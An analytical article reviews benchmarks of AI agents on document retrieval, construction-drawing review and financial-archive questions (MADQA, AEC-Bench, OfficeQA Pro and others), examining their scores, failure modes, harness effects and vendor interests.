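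The researchers first checked whether someone could find the evidence by searching for words from the question. They removed common words and searched all 18,619 pages for the rest, singly and in runs of two or three.

| Search string taken from the question | Pages found (median) | Share of found pages that are evidence | Share of evidence pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 4,125 | 0.03% | 99% |
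| Two words in a row | 24 | 2.6% | 86% |
| Three words in a row | 1 | 1.9% | 51% |

Short search strings return far too many pages and long ones miss half the evidence, so an agent has to work out which words the document is likely to use.

Finding the page is often not enough either. Seeing the page's layout or visual marks, such as tables, form fields, checkboxes and handwriting, helps with about 57% of the questions. One question is which state scored highest for its cycling policies in a 2015 ranking. The ranking shows the scores only as shades of blue, so a text search can find the right page but not the answer.

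The main agents used BM25 to search the extracted text. Each search returned images of the five best-matching pages. An agent had ten steps and had to use the last one to answer, so it could see at most 45 pages per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 500 test questions. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

| Searcher | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents |
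|---|---|---|---|
| People who received the evidence pages | 99.4 | 100 | 98.0 |
| People with the search tool | 82.2 | 79.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2 | 66.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6 | 66.8 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 60.1 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.9 | 48.0 | 48.0 |

People whom the tester gave the evidence pages ("oracle pages") scored 17 points higher than people or agents who had to search. The paper rounds this gap to "nearly 20%" and attributes it to search. That explanation is convincing for people. One participant, asked whether a sodium level was normal, found the test result but not the separate page with the normal range. The evidence is weaker for agents, because the paper compares agents that searched with people who did not have to, and does not report how the same agents would have done with the oracle pages.

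The researchers' choice of test questions also affects the size of the gap. To keep the test difficult as models improved, they reserved 100 of the 500 places for questions that at most a tenth of 16 models had answered correctly. This partly explains why those models reach a ceiling near 80%. People given the oracle pages scored nearly perfectly, which shows that the hard questions do have findable answers.

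Across 17 agents, 36% of failures came from using the wrong document, 23% from using the wrong page of the right document, and 29% from misreading the right page. In the other 13%, the agent gave no answer. For the strongest models, misreading was the most common failure, and the researchers conclude that these models have largely solved search.

But their method counts an agent as having found the right page if it cites any page in the evidence set. An agent that cited clause 2.4 but never opened Amendment 3 would count as having misread the evidence rather than missed part of it. The conclusion is therefore better supported for questions that need one page than for those that need several.

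Questions were harder when the evidence pages had little in common. On questions that needed several pages of one document, five models averaged 72% when the pages were very similar in meaning and 35% when they were very different. The 35% comes from only 23 questions, and scores did not fall steadily between the two extremes. The number of pages separating the evidence hardly mattered. When the evidence was in separate documents, the drop was much smaller, from 80% to 72%. Such questions often compare two named things, so it is clear what the agent should look for.

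### Does more searching pay off?

People and Gemini 3 Pro reached the same accuracy but often succeeded on different questions. People correctly answered 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini correctly answered 53 that people missed. At least one of them was right on about 93% of the questions, but a firm that used both would still need to know which answer to trust.

People answered about half of the questions correctly after a single query, compared with about 12% for Gemini. The difference in search results was smaller, with the first query finding the right document about 80% of the time for people and 70% for Gemini.

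When a first query failed, people quickly changed their approach, while agents often repeated the search with slightly different words. The researchers measured how far each query's meaning moved from the one before, on a scale where 0 means no change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's queries moved by 0.38 on average and GPT-4.1 Nano's by 0.10. When the first query missed the right document, Claude eventually found it in more than 90% of cases and GPT-4.1 Nano in 12%. For door 214, an agent might unproductively search for "door 214 fire rating", then "fire rating of door 214", then "door 214 fire resistance", when the useful step is to list the amendments.

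MADQA uses the Kuiper statistic to measure whether extra effort improves accuracy. The calculation sorts the questions by how many steps the agent took, from fewest to most, and keeps a running total. Each correct answer adds 1 minus the agent's average accuracy, and each wrong answer subtracts the average accuracy. The statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total.

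If an agent gets six of ten questions right and those six are the ones it finished fastest, the total rises by 0.4 six times, to 2.4, and then falls back to zero, so the statistic is 2.4. If the right and wrong answers are instead evenly mixed, the total stays between about −0.4 and 0.4, and the statistic is about 0.8. A high value means the agent searched longest on the questions it got wrong.

People scored 14.6, Gemini 3 Pro 25.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35.1, GPT-5 52.6 and GPT-5 Mini 73.2. Random variation alone would produce a score of about 11 with 500 questions and an accuracy of 82%, so for people the number of steps had little to do with success.

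The measure's largest possible value depends on accuracy, so it is fair for comparing people with Gemini but less reliable for comparing agents with different accuracy. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano had a low value of 28.6 but answered only 19.5% of the questions correctly. A high value also does not prove that the effort was wasted, because hard questions justify more searching and still produce more errors.

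Another setup removed the limits on searching by letting the model write its own code to divide up the whole collection and pass parts of it to further model calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 70.5% in this setup, even though the test used over 270 million tokens and cost $850. The model still processed an average of only 540,000 tokens per question, about 4% of the collection.

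In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the ordinary search agent at about $45. They said the best agents now match human accuracy but work "5 times less efficiently", and both reach a ceiling. The talk repeats the paper's earlier scores, so the agent that matched human accuracy used Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may do better.

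### Stopping at the first plausible page

An agent can also search too little. *Needle in the Web* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested six search systems on 663 sets of three vague statements. For each set, the system had to find a web page that contained all three. Many pages match one statement, such as one about scientists extracting proteins from some ancient material, but very few match all three. No system found the right page more than about 33% of the time. Human experts, given 15 minutes per question, succeeded on about 80% of a sample.

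The systems often settled on a snippet in the search results without checking each candidate page. Some also received only the chunks that matched their query rather than full pages, so they sometimes failed to choose the right page even when it appeared in the results. The systems used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the scores are out of date.

Unlike those web pages, the old clause 2.4 would pass a careful check, because it concerns the right kind of door and note 7 refers to it by number. A closer reading would not reveal that an amendment has replaced the figure. The agent that stops here and the agent that keeps rephrasing its query both lack a count of the pages in the evidence set.

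Following every reference automatically gives an agent a better rule for when to stop. *NitiBench* (2025) does this for Thai law, with a component that fetches each section mentioned in a search result, then the sections mentioned in those, and so on. In the clinic's folder, the same method would lead from the door schedule to note 7, then to clause 2.4. It would stop there without reaching Amendment 3, because clause 2.4 doesn't refer to it.

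## Why do agents fail on construction drawings and other dense diagrams?

An agent that has opened the right sheet still has to understand the drawing on it. Much of a drawing's meaning depends on position, such as where a label's line ends or which grid line a column stands on, and on how many times a symbol appears. On sheet A-601, the label "smoke seal" is correct only if its line runs to the edge of the door.

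An agent can fail on a drawing because it doesn't find the evidence, misunderstands the geometry, or lacks the professional judgement to tell which findings matter. A better search tool would help an agent that opens the wrong sheet, but not one that follows a line to the wrong part of a door.

### How AEC-Bench tests drawing review

AEC-Bench, which Mankodiya and colleagues released in March 2026, contains 196 tasks in nine families. The documents are real, but experts planted many of the mistakes in them, such as a wrong callout, a reference to a detail that doesn't exist, or a changed value in a specification. Software matched the lettering of each edit to the original and compared images of the page before and after the edit. The agent writes its findings to a file, and a verifier program scores them from 0 to 100 against the known answers, with partial credit.

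GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 ran in the Codex harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted every task once with standard tools and once with added tools from Nomic, the company where three of the paper's four authors work. Nomic's tools provide text with its layout, the references between sheets, and embedding search. The table shows the average scores of the four models.

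| Task | Scope | Number of tasks | Standard tools | With Nomic's tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer technical questions about a detail | One sheet | 14 | 46.4 | 78.6 | +32.2 |
| Check that a detail's title fits what it shows | One sheet | 15 | 63.4 | 61.7 | −1.7 |
| Check that callouts describe what they point to | One sheet | 14 | 32.2 | 28.6 | −3.6 |
| Find cross-references that lead nowhere | One drawing set | 51 | 74.6 | 71.6 | −3.0 |
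| Compare the sheet index with the sheets' own titles | One drawing set | 14 | 80.9 | 82.1 | +1.2 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | One drawing set | 24 | 71.1 | 70.6 | −0.5 |
| Find conflicts between specifications and drawings | Several documents | 16 | 38.5 | 59.3 | +20.8 |
| Find the right file, sheet and detail | Several documents | 12 | 75.0 | 93.8 | +18.8 |
| Review a submittal | Several documents | 36 | 12.6 | 19.5 | +6.9 |

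The callout row corrects what looks like a misprint. The published table gives Opus 4.6 a score of 0.0 with standard tools, which would make the average change a rise of 3.6 points, but the paper's text reports a fall of 3.6. The text also says that the models scored 100% on the two callout tasks where the wording alone reveals the defect, so Opus cannot have scored zero on all 14. If its score was 28.6, the same as both OpenAI models, the average change matches the text. A change of 3.6 points in either direction is two answers out of 56.

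Most of the other changes are just as uncertain. In a family of 14 tasks, one extra correct answer raises a model's score by seven points. Even the large gain in finding the right sheet comes from about nine more correct answers in 48 attempts. The average score for tracing references barely changed, but with Nomic's tools both OpenAI models scored lower and both Claude models scored higher, by roughly 6 to 12 points each. With only one run per task, we can't tell whether that difference would persist.

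### Is finding the right sheet the main difficulty?

In their announcement of the benchmark, Mankodiya and colleagues call retrieval, not reasoning, the main bottleneck. They argue that agents often fail before they start reasoning because they cannot find the right sheet, detail or document. Their evidence is the three large gains in the table, which came from tools that make documents easier to search. Nomic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the announcement also promotes the company's own agent, which came first in all three scopes.

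The results only partly support the claim. The largest gain was on questions about a detail, which need only one sheet. Nomic's tools may have helped the agents find the right detail on a crowded page or given them more readable text, but the experiment doesn't show which. On the task that was most purely about search, finding a file, sheet and detail, the agents already scored 75 with standard tools.

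With standard tools, the agents averaged 47 on the three single-sheet tasks and 76 on the three that span a drawing set. This suggests that finding sheets is not the main difficulty, because if it were, the single-sheet tasks should be the easiest. The scoring rules differ between tasks, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

The scores make more sense if the main factor is whether the text contains the answer. An agent can compare a sheet index with the sheets' titles by extracting both and matching the strings, which coding agents do well. The agents' usual tool, pdftotext, is reasonable for this task but poor for callouts, because it drops their lines.

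Like MADQA, AEC-Bench doesn't show how the same agents would have done with the oracle pages, but a newer test, *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar comparison. It used drawing sets from real infrastructure projects and asked 330 questions in two ways. In one, the model received the evidence pages along with two similar-looking decoys. In the other, it had to find the evidence in a set of about 30 pages and could view pages up to 24 times.

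OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 96.1% of questions correctly when given the relevant pages and 94.5% when it had to find them. Five other models' scores fell by between three and about eight percentage points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 40.0% to 8.2%. Short follow-up questions showed that the weaker models did worse mostly because they missed facts, not because they were less able to combine them. The share of questions for which Qwen3.8-27B had read all the necessary facts fell from 56% to 42%.

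Search was therefore a serious obstacle for the weakest model and a minor one for the best. But the set had only thirty pages, and each question specified what to look for. A clinic's project folder may hold hundreds of sheets, and nothing in the question about door 214 suggests looking for an amendment.

### Following a line to the right object

The callout tasks give the clearest evidence that agents have trouble with geometry. The researchers created each defect by changing a callout's words but not its line or the drawing. Of the 14 tasks, two contain a defect that the words alone reveal, ten require the agent to follow the line, and two contain no defect. All the models caught the defects revealed by the words. On the ten tasks that require following the line, they succeeded in two of 40 attempts (5%), and both successes were apparently by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

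Codex converted pages to images far more often than Claude Code did, but it still solved none of the ten. Mankodiya and colleagues found that the agents looked at the drawings extensively but could not tell which object a label referred to.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated this skill in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* by drawing wires that never cross or overlap, with coloured dots along each one. The model had to list the dots on one wire in order. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 76.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.5%. Depending on the model, 40% to 54% of the errors were jumps, in which the model started on the correct wire and then continued along a neighbouring one.

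The researchers then used a single spiral with eight dots and varied only the distance between its turns. The table shows how often people and models listed all the dots correctly.

| | Widely spaced turns | Tightly spaced turns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

Doubling the image resolution brought no substantial recovery, so blurred lines do not explain the drop.

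Agents fail partly because of how the model processes an image. A vision encoder converts small patches of the image into lists of numbers, which the language model then uses. Hong and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover facts from those numbers in a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The classifiers always recovered the colour of the dot in the current patch. When two other lines ran nearby, their accuracy in predicting the next dot along the line fell from 57% to 37%, and the model's own accuracy in tracing the line fell from 100% to 28%. The encoder still represented each dot, but it held less information about which way the line continued.

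Larger encoders and explicit tracing instructions helped little. The models could describe essentially the right procedure for tracing a line, but giving them their own instructions barely improved their scores. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 points, although most other models gained little. GPT-5.4 improved partly by dividing the spiral into rings and working out the order of the dots from their positions instead of tracing the line. That works for a regular shape, but the callout lines on a crowded sheet don't follow a formula.

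### Counting symbols without labels

Symbols cause trouble for a similar reason. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models could count the doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets in 120 floor plans. The table shows how often three leading models of the time gave the exact number.

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% |
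| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% |

The paper's abstract suggests that models often reach 40% to 55% on doors and windows, but no model in its detailed results exceeds 39% on either.

Bedrooms and toilets usually have a written label, such as "WC", so a model can count them by counting labels. Most doors and windows appear only as arcs, gaps and thin lines, drawn in styles that vary between offices. The same models did much better on text. On a separate set of questions about 21 drawings, the top models read written information correctly 70% to 95% of the time, while counting remained their weakest skill.

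Some of the gap may have other causes. A plan usually has more doors than bedrooms, so there are more chances to be off by one, and Gemini's door counts were wrong by only 15% on average. A model could also identify every symbol and still give the wrong number if it didn't follow the counting rules. Each half of a double door counted separately, a sliding door counted as a window, and several adjoining windows counted as one. But an estimator ordering doors still needs the exact number.

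Professional engineers find such counting easy. *DrawingVQA* (Jung, Fu and Golparvar-Fard, 2026) contains 92 questions about structural drawings. The drawings come from private projects, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Gemini 3 Pro answered 77.2% correctly, about the same as graduates and young professionals (78.2%), while people with at least three years' experience scored 94.9%.

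The gap was widest in quantity take-off, the work of counting and measuring what a contractor must buy. Gemini scored 33.3% and the experienced professionals scored 96.6%. Judging by the percentages, this category has only 12 questions, of which Gemini got four right. A much smaller model, InternVL3.5-8B, got seven right, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best, but better evidence that models as a group were far behind professionals.

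Giving a model the original PDF instead of an image did not reliably help. In *DrawingVQA*, two older OpenAI models gained 5.4 points from the change, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15.2. Models often failed on questions such as how many columns stand along grid line Q, although the file contains both the letter Q and the line. The model receives the two as separate items and has to infer that the letter labels the line.

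A model may also give the usual answer instead of the one shown in the drawing. In one example, researchers erased the small circle that means a joint should be welded all the way around. Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the all-around weld, which is how builders normally fix that kind of anchor. This is a single example, but the error would matter in a review, because a review is meant to catch places where a drawing departs from normal practice.

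### Knowing which findings matter

Submittal review had by far the lowest scores in AEC-Bench. The best result was 23.1, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Nomic's tools. Mankodiya and colleagues report that agents listed too many findings, many of them false positives. For door 214, an agent might flag a missing paint colour, an undated data sheet, an unusual hinge and perhaps the fire rating, which is the one problem that should stop the order. The architect would have to check every finding to identify it.

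The researchers attribute the low scores to a lack of the professional judgement needed to decide which discrepancies are serious enough to report. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Submittal review also requires evidence from several documents, and scores rose from 12.6 to 19.5 when Nomic's tools made that evidence easier to find. The verifier also recognises only the findings in its answer key. The researchers acknowledge that reviewers can reasonably disagree on this task, so an agent may have lost points for a complaint that some architects would accept.

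The agents may also not have known what the reviewer wanted. *Buildrix* (2026), a pilot with eight real building-engineering tasks and 414 runs, found that a clear, structured request raised the average score from 27 to 75, a larger effect than changing the model or the amount of reasoning. Giving agents expert knowledge did not improve the average. With only eight tasks, the result may not carry over to submittals, but an architect could easily tell an agent which kinds of discrepancy to report and which to ignore before concluding that it lacks judgement.

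### How much have newer models improved?

Large drawings were still difficult for models in October 2026, even when they received the right sheet. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models 377 questions about 107 mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. An answer counted as correct only if every essential part was right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 52.7%.

The researchers sorted a sample of wrong answers by the point at which the model went wrong:

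| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The model misread a number, symbol or other local detail | 12.1% |
| It attached the detail to the wrong object | 17.2% |
| It misunderstood a relation, such as what connects to what | 47.3% |
| It had the evidence but combined or calculated it wrongly | 23.4% |

About two-thirds of these errors concern how things on the sheet belong together, the same skill that the callout and line-tracing tests measure.

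Poor visibility explains some of the failures. When four models received four overlapping close-ups along with the full sheet, their average rose from 36% to 49%. When they instead chose up to two regions to reread, the average rose only to 41%, and on mechanical drawings it fell, perhaps because they sometimes chose the wrong regions.

LED-BENCH did not include the GPT-6 models, which are much better at reading drawings. Zheng and colleagues tested both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models on 1,800 questions about single sheets. Each question requires the model to connect a printed value with the object it describes. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 72.2% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 93.3%. Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, and the model has to select exactly the right ones, so a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of success.

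The weakness that AEC-Bench exposed in spring is therefore much smaller in the best current models. These questions are still easier than a review, because they specify which value to examine. An agent checking the callouts on a sheet has to examine all of them without knowing which, if any, is wrong.

In November 2026, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues) tested agents on other kinds of diagram by asking them to fill in a set of values from a PDF. In one invented document about a water network, the agent has to find the number of customer accounts in a district. The diagram shows zone Z229 with two pipes, one with an open valve and the other with a closed one. A work record on another page shows that a crew later reversed both valves, which moved the zone into a different district. The agent has to trace the pipes, apply the change, look up the accounts of five zones and add them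 to get 679. If it uses only the diagram, it misses the change and gets 628, much as an agent might approve door 214 without taking Amendment 3 into account.

The test has 100 documents, 52 of them with difficult visual material. The table shows how many of those documents three leading systems completed without error. LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaExtract, also built the test.

| Kind of document | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | LlamaExtract's best setting |
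|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams of connected parts | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Charts and maps | 20 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Very long single pages | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

In every cell of this table, the system's average F1 score for individual values was at least 92, even where it completed no document perfectly. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 61 of the 100 documents without error, and GPT-6 Astra completed 59. For a firm that needs every value to be right, the count of perfect documents is a better measure than the F1 score of how many documents would need correction.

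These figures do not predict performance on ordinary paperwork. The researchers generated the documents with software and made them harder until few trial systems could complete them perfectly, and some of those trial systems also appear in the final results. They ran each system only once per document. The documents come from fields such as finance, energy and health care, so they do not directly test performance on construction drawings.

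The agents' records show how they got past some of the visual difficulties. On a scanned chart, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that straightened the image, traced the lines and measured their ends against the chart's scales. Agents that can do this rely less on the model's ability to follow a line by eye. Zhang and colleagues found that agents commonly failed by misapplying a written rule, such as one about which items count towards a total, but they also got some relationships in diagrams wrong.

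The long pages imitate documents such as oil well logs, which would be several metres long in print. An agent has to enlarge part of such a page to read it, and the scale may then be out of view. On one log, the natural radiation curve runs off the right edge at 150 units and reappears at the left, where the same positions now represent 150 to 300. An agent that looks only at the enlarged part can read the curve's position correctly but report a value 150 units too low.

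GPT-6 Astra reached an F1 score of 99.7 for the values on these long pages, at an average cost of $11.39 a page. But it scored only 14.0 for visual grounding, which also requires marking where each value came from. The best grounding score by any system was 27.7, and all eight specialised extraction services scored zero. A mark counts only if it overlaps the correct box closely enough, which is a strict test on such a large page. Still, a person checking one of Astra's readings might have to search metres of chart for it.

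Reproducing a drawing is easier for agents than understanding its parts. Engineers organise a drawing file into layers, named groups such as outlines, reinforcement and dimensions, so that they can select or hide one kind of object at a time. A printed page doesn't show these layers. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to rebuild printed pages as editable files, it scored 95.5 for placing the lines correctly but 59.9 when each line also had to be on the right layer. On one drawing of a bridge pier, those scores were 100 and 12. The rebuilt drawing would look right when printed, but an engineer who tried to select all the reinforcement would get the wrong objects.

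GPT-6 Astra had even more trouble changing a design. Given an existing sheet and new dimensions, it wrote only 48% of the changed values correctly. It would have scored six points higher overall by returning the old sheet as it was. In one task, the support at the end of a bridge became wider and skewed. Astra drew it as a rectangle, calculated a length of 7,902 millimetres for one reinforcing bar instead of 8,712, and left another bar unchanged, so every total on the sheet was wrong.

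## Why do agents take wrong figures from large financial archives?

One wrong figure can ruin a financial calculation even if the agent does the arithmetic correctly. Agents are likely to take wrong figures from financial archives because these archives often contain several values for what sounds like the same quantity. A later report revises a figure, a neighbouring table defines the category differently, or the unit changes from one decade to the next.

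*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test from the data-software company Databricks, has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins. The Treasury published these reports on federal finances monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. The archive has 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. Issues from before 1996 are paper scans. Many of the PDFs came with a text layer, but the researchers removed it, so agents can't extract the text with pdftotext and have to recognise the characters themselves.

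According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, people wrote the questions and answers while searching the bulletins, and many questions went through several rounds of human review. The company has still had to revise some of them since publishing the test. A program scores the answers and accepts only exact matches, so an answer that is off by 1% gets no credit.

In March 2026, the leading models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly from memory and fewer than 12% with web access. Three agents with access to the archive itself averaged 34.1%, and none got more than half right. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each in its maker's own harness.

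### Several plausible numbers for one quantity

A bulletin page reproduced in *OfficeQA Pro* shows who owned the government's marketable debt. Its table sorts the same $535.7 billion of securities by remaining term twice. The first part goes by the date on which a security falls due or the Treasury may first repay it early, and the second goes by the final due date. The row labels are the same in both parts. These are three of the rows, in millions of dollars:

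| Row label | By earliest repayment date | By final due date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 259,577 | 257,400 |
| 5 to 10 years | 55,088 | 50,437 |
| 20 years and over | 24,245 | 33,254 |

Suppose someone asks how much debt had at least 20 years left until its final due date. An agent that searches the page for "20 years and over" finds 24,245 first. If it stops there, its answer is $9 billion too low, even though the number comes from a row with the right label.

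The column headings contain numbers too. One heading, "5,389 commercial banks", gives the number of banks in the survey. Below it is 6,461, the value in millions of dollars of the Treasury bills those banks held. Converting the table to text can push stacked headings down into the data, where the count of banks may look like a dollar figure of about the right size.

Older accounts can also mislead agents because some entries make sense only when read with the row above. Databricks built a second test, OfficeQA Pro V2, from the federal government's accounts of receipts and expenditures, an archive of about 1,400 PDFs and 120,000 pages dating from 1793 to 2024. One of its easier questions asks what John Jay, the first Chief Justice, earned in the second half of 1793. The page lists four payments to Jay, but only those from July and November count. Some entries read "do.", short for "ditto",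 so the row above shows what the payment was for. If the extracted text puts the rows in the wrong order, "do." appears to repeat the wrong entry.

An agent that builds a long series by looking for the same label every year may add together figures that measure different things, because the archive's definitions change over time. The government had switched from calendar years to fiscal years by the mid-nineteenth century, and elsewhere in the archive categories change their names, their units and the accounts they include.

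On the second archive, Databricks lists three persistent kinds of failure, similar to those it saw on the first. Agents misread pages, fail to reconcile figures when accounting conventions change, and mistake which organisations or categories a figure covers. Databricks does not report how often each occurs.

### One wrong input in a correct calculation

Another question in V2 asks for the average annual increase in spending on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, from fiscal year 1990 to 1994. The agent has to find five annual figures and fit a line to them by ordinary least squares, the standard method for finding the line closest to a set of points. The answer is the line's slope, in millions of dollars, to two decimal places.

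With five consecutive years, the calculation is short. Each year's distance from the middle year is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The slope is the sum of each distance times that year's figure, divided by the sum of the squared distances, which is 10. If y₁ to y₅ are the five figures:

slope = (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅) / 10

For the invented round figures 98,000, 104,000, 119,000, 131,000 and 145,000, the slope is 12,100.00, an increase of $12.1 billion a year. The table shows the result when the agent gets one input wrong and does everything else correctly.

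| Wrong input | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12,100.00 |
| The first published figure for 1990 (97,500), since revised to 98,000 | 12,200.00 |
| The 1993 figure, from the neighbouring column, in place of the 1994 figure | 9,300.00 |
| A 1990 figure from before the deduction of patients' premiums (110,000) | 9,700.00 |
| The 1994 figure in thousands of dollars instead of millions | 28,983,100.00 |
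| Any wrong figure for 1992 | 12,100.00 |

The unit error is the largest but the least dangerous, because a simple check would show that an increase of $29 trillion a year is absurd. The outdated 1990 figure changes the answer by less than 1%, which nobody would find suspicious, and repeating the calculation would give the same wrong answer.

An error in the 1992 figure doesn't change the answer, because the middle year has a weight of zero, so the agent would still get full marks. A correct final answer therefore doesn't show that every input was correct, which matters if a colleague later reuses the agent's table of Medicare spending for something else.

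Agents can easily pick up an outdated figure. Each annual statement gives spending for the year just ended and, in another column, an updated figure for the year before. An agent looking for Medicare spending in 1990 would naturally open the 1990 statement and stop at the number under the right heading, but the revised figure is in the 1991 statement.

The wording of the question adds to the difficulty because it refers to "the reported annual Medicare outlay figures" without mentioning revisions. Databricks explains that the agent must use the latest revised figure for each year, so an agent that consistently used the first published figures would score zero, even though its reading of the question was defensible. In an actual review, the person asking could prevent this by stating which version they want, and the agent could help by reporting which version it used.

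Other questions need many more figures. One asks for a forecast of the combined spending of five government bodies in 1989, based on the previous eight years. That takes at least 40 figures from eight annual statements, and the agent has to calculate some of those figures by adding up smaller accounts.

The forecast uses the Theta method, which averages two predictions. The first extends a straight trend line by one year. The second doubles every year's distance from the trend line, then forecasts the modified series by exponential smoothing, a running average in which a number α sets the weight of the newest year. In this question, α can be as high as 1, which makes the second prediction equal to the last value of the modified series.

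If y is the actual total for 1988, T is the trend line's value for that year, and b is the line's slope, the first prediction is T + b. If α is 1, the second is 2y − T, and the forecast is the average of the two, y + b/2, which is the 1988 total plus half a year's trend. If the 1988 total is $24 million too high, the slope rises by a twelfth of that, or $2 million, and the forecast is $25 million too high. An agent could get all 35 figures for the first seven years right and still fail because of one outdated figure for 1988.

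### How much have scores improved?

Better document conversion prevents some of these errors. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that agents' scores rose by a relative average of 16.1% when they received the bulletins as structured text from Databricks' own parser. From a starting score of 34.1%, that would be five or six percentage points, or about seven more correct answers out of 133. Databricks sells this parser, so it has an interest in the result. Even when the parser puts a figure under the right heading, an agent can still miss that the Treasury revised the figure a year later.

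Published scores on OfficeQA Pro had roughly doubled by September 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude 5.1 models reported 69.0%. But the agents in that test had an easier job because Anthropic gave them the bulletins as extracted text, along with tools for running code, while the agents tested in March had to work from PDFs with no text layer.

| Agent | Form of the documents | Score |
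|---|---|---|
| Average of three agents, March 2026 | PDFs without a text layer | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, tested by Databricks | Page images | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, tested by Anthropic | Extracted text | 67.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, tested by Anthropic | Extracted text | 69.0% |

The two middle rows show how much the setup can matter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards, yet their scores differ by nine points, or about 12 questions. Some of the gap may come from the safeguards or from differences between the two companies' harnesses. Anthropic warns that scores on this test are highly sensitive to the harness and that all models do substantially worse when they have to parse the original PDFs.

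Comparing only agents that had to read the pages themselves gives a fairer measure of progress. The best of the three agents in March scored below 50%, and Fable 5 later scored 57.9%. That improvement is real but much smaller than the jump from 34.1% to 69.0%. Small differences in score mean little because the test has only 133 questions, and Fable 5.1 leads Mythos 5 by two or three questions.

Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026, but the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* does not include OfficeQA Pro. The table shows a large gain in reading specialised charts without tools, from 44.8% for Fable 5.1 to 73.4% for Fable 5.2. That skill would help little on OfficeQA Pro, because only about 3% of its questions require an agent to interpret a chart or figure, and most depend on tables.

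### Do the gains carry over to a new archive?

Higher scores on the Treasury Bulletins could mean that agents have improved at this kind of work, or that developers have adapted their agents to that archive. The original questions came out in late 2025, and Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so the model could have seen material about them. There is no evidence that it did, but a test on different documents is more convincing.

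Databricks created V2 for this purpose and first used it in a competition, the Grounded Reasoning Cup. Eleven academic teams built agents without seeing the archive or the questions. They averaged 41.1%, and the winning team got 57 of the 90 questions right, or 63.3%.

AI agents wrote the V2 questions, unlike those in the first test. One agent searched the archive for evidence on a given topic and period and wrote a question with its answer. Other agents then tried to solve it from scratch, and a further agent reviewed their solutions. People checked the remaining questions and kept only those they considered unambiguous. Databricks also removed questions that a model could answer from memory or through web search alone. Using agents makes it easier to produce a new test, but it may favour questions that agents can already solve, because people check only the questions that remain after agents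 have tried to solve them.

Databricks also tested standard agents, running Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex. It then ran the same models in Genie, its own commercial agent for answering questions about a company's data. The results come as two averages for different groups of models:

| Group | Makers' own harnesses | Genie | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) | 37.5% | 52.8% | 15.3 |
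| Five models, including the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0% | 50.0% | 24.0 |

Databricks's four-model and five-model figures are easy to confuse. It gives the four-model average of 37.5% and, a few sentences later, the five-model gain of 24 points, and describes the models as the same. Adding these numbers gives 61.5%, which can't be Genie's average because its best single result was 60%. The five-model group started much lower and gained more, so Genie seems to have helped weaker models most. Sonnet 5, for example, scored only 15.6% in Claude Code.

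Databricks sells Genie, wrote the test and ran both sides of the comparison. Genie also worked from documents that Databricks had already parsed, while the standard agents had to parse them during the task. Any firm could parse its documents in advance, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from this preparation and how much from the way Genie searches and manages its work.

Preparing the documents lowered the cost. In Claude Code, Fable 5 often got stuck trying repeatedly to parse many files, and an average attempt cost $37.36. In Genie, the average fell to about $4 and the score rose by 14.4 points. These figures exclude the one-time cost of parsing all 120,000 pages, so the saving is largest for a firm that asks many questions of the same archive. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.3% in Codex at $4.70 an attempt, while Sonnet 5 cost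 slightly more and scored less than half as high.

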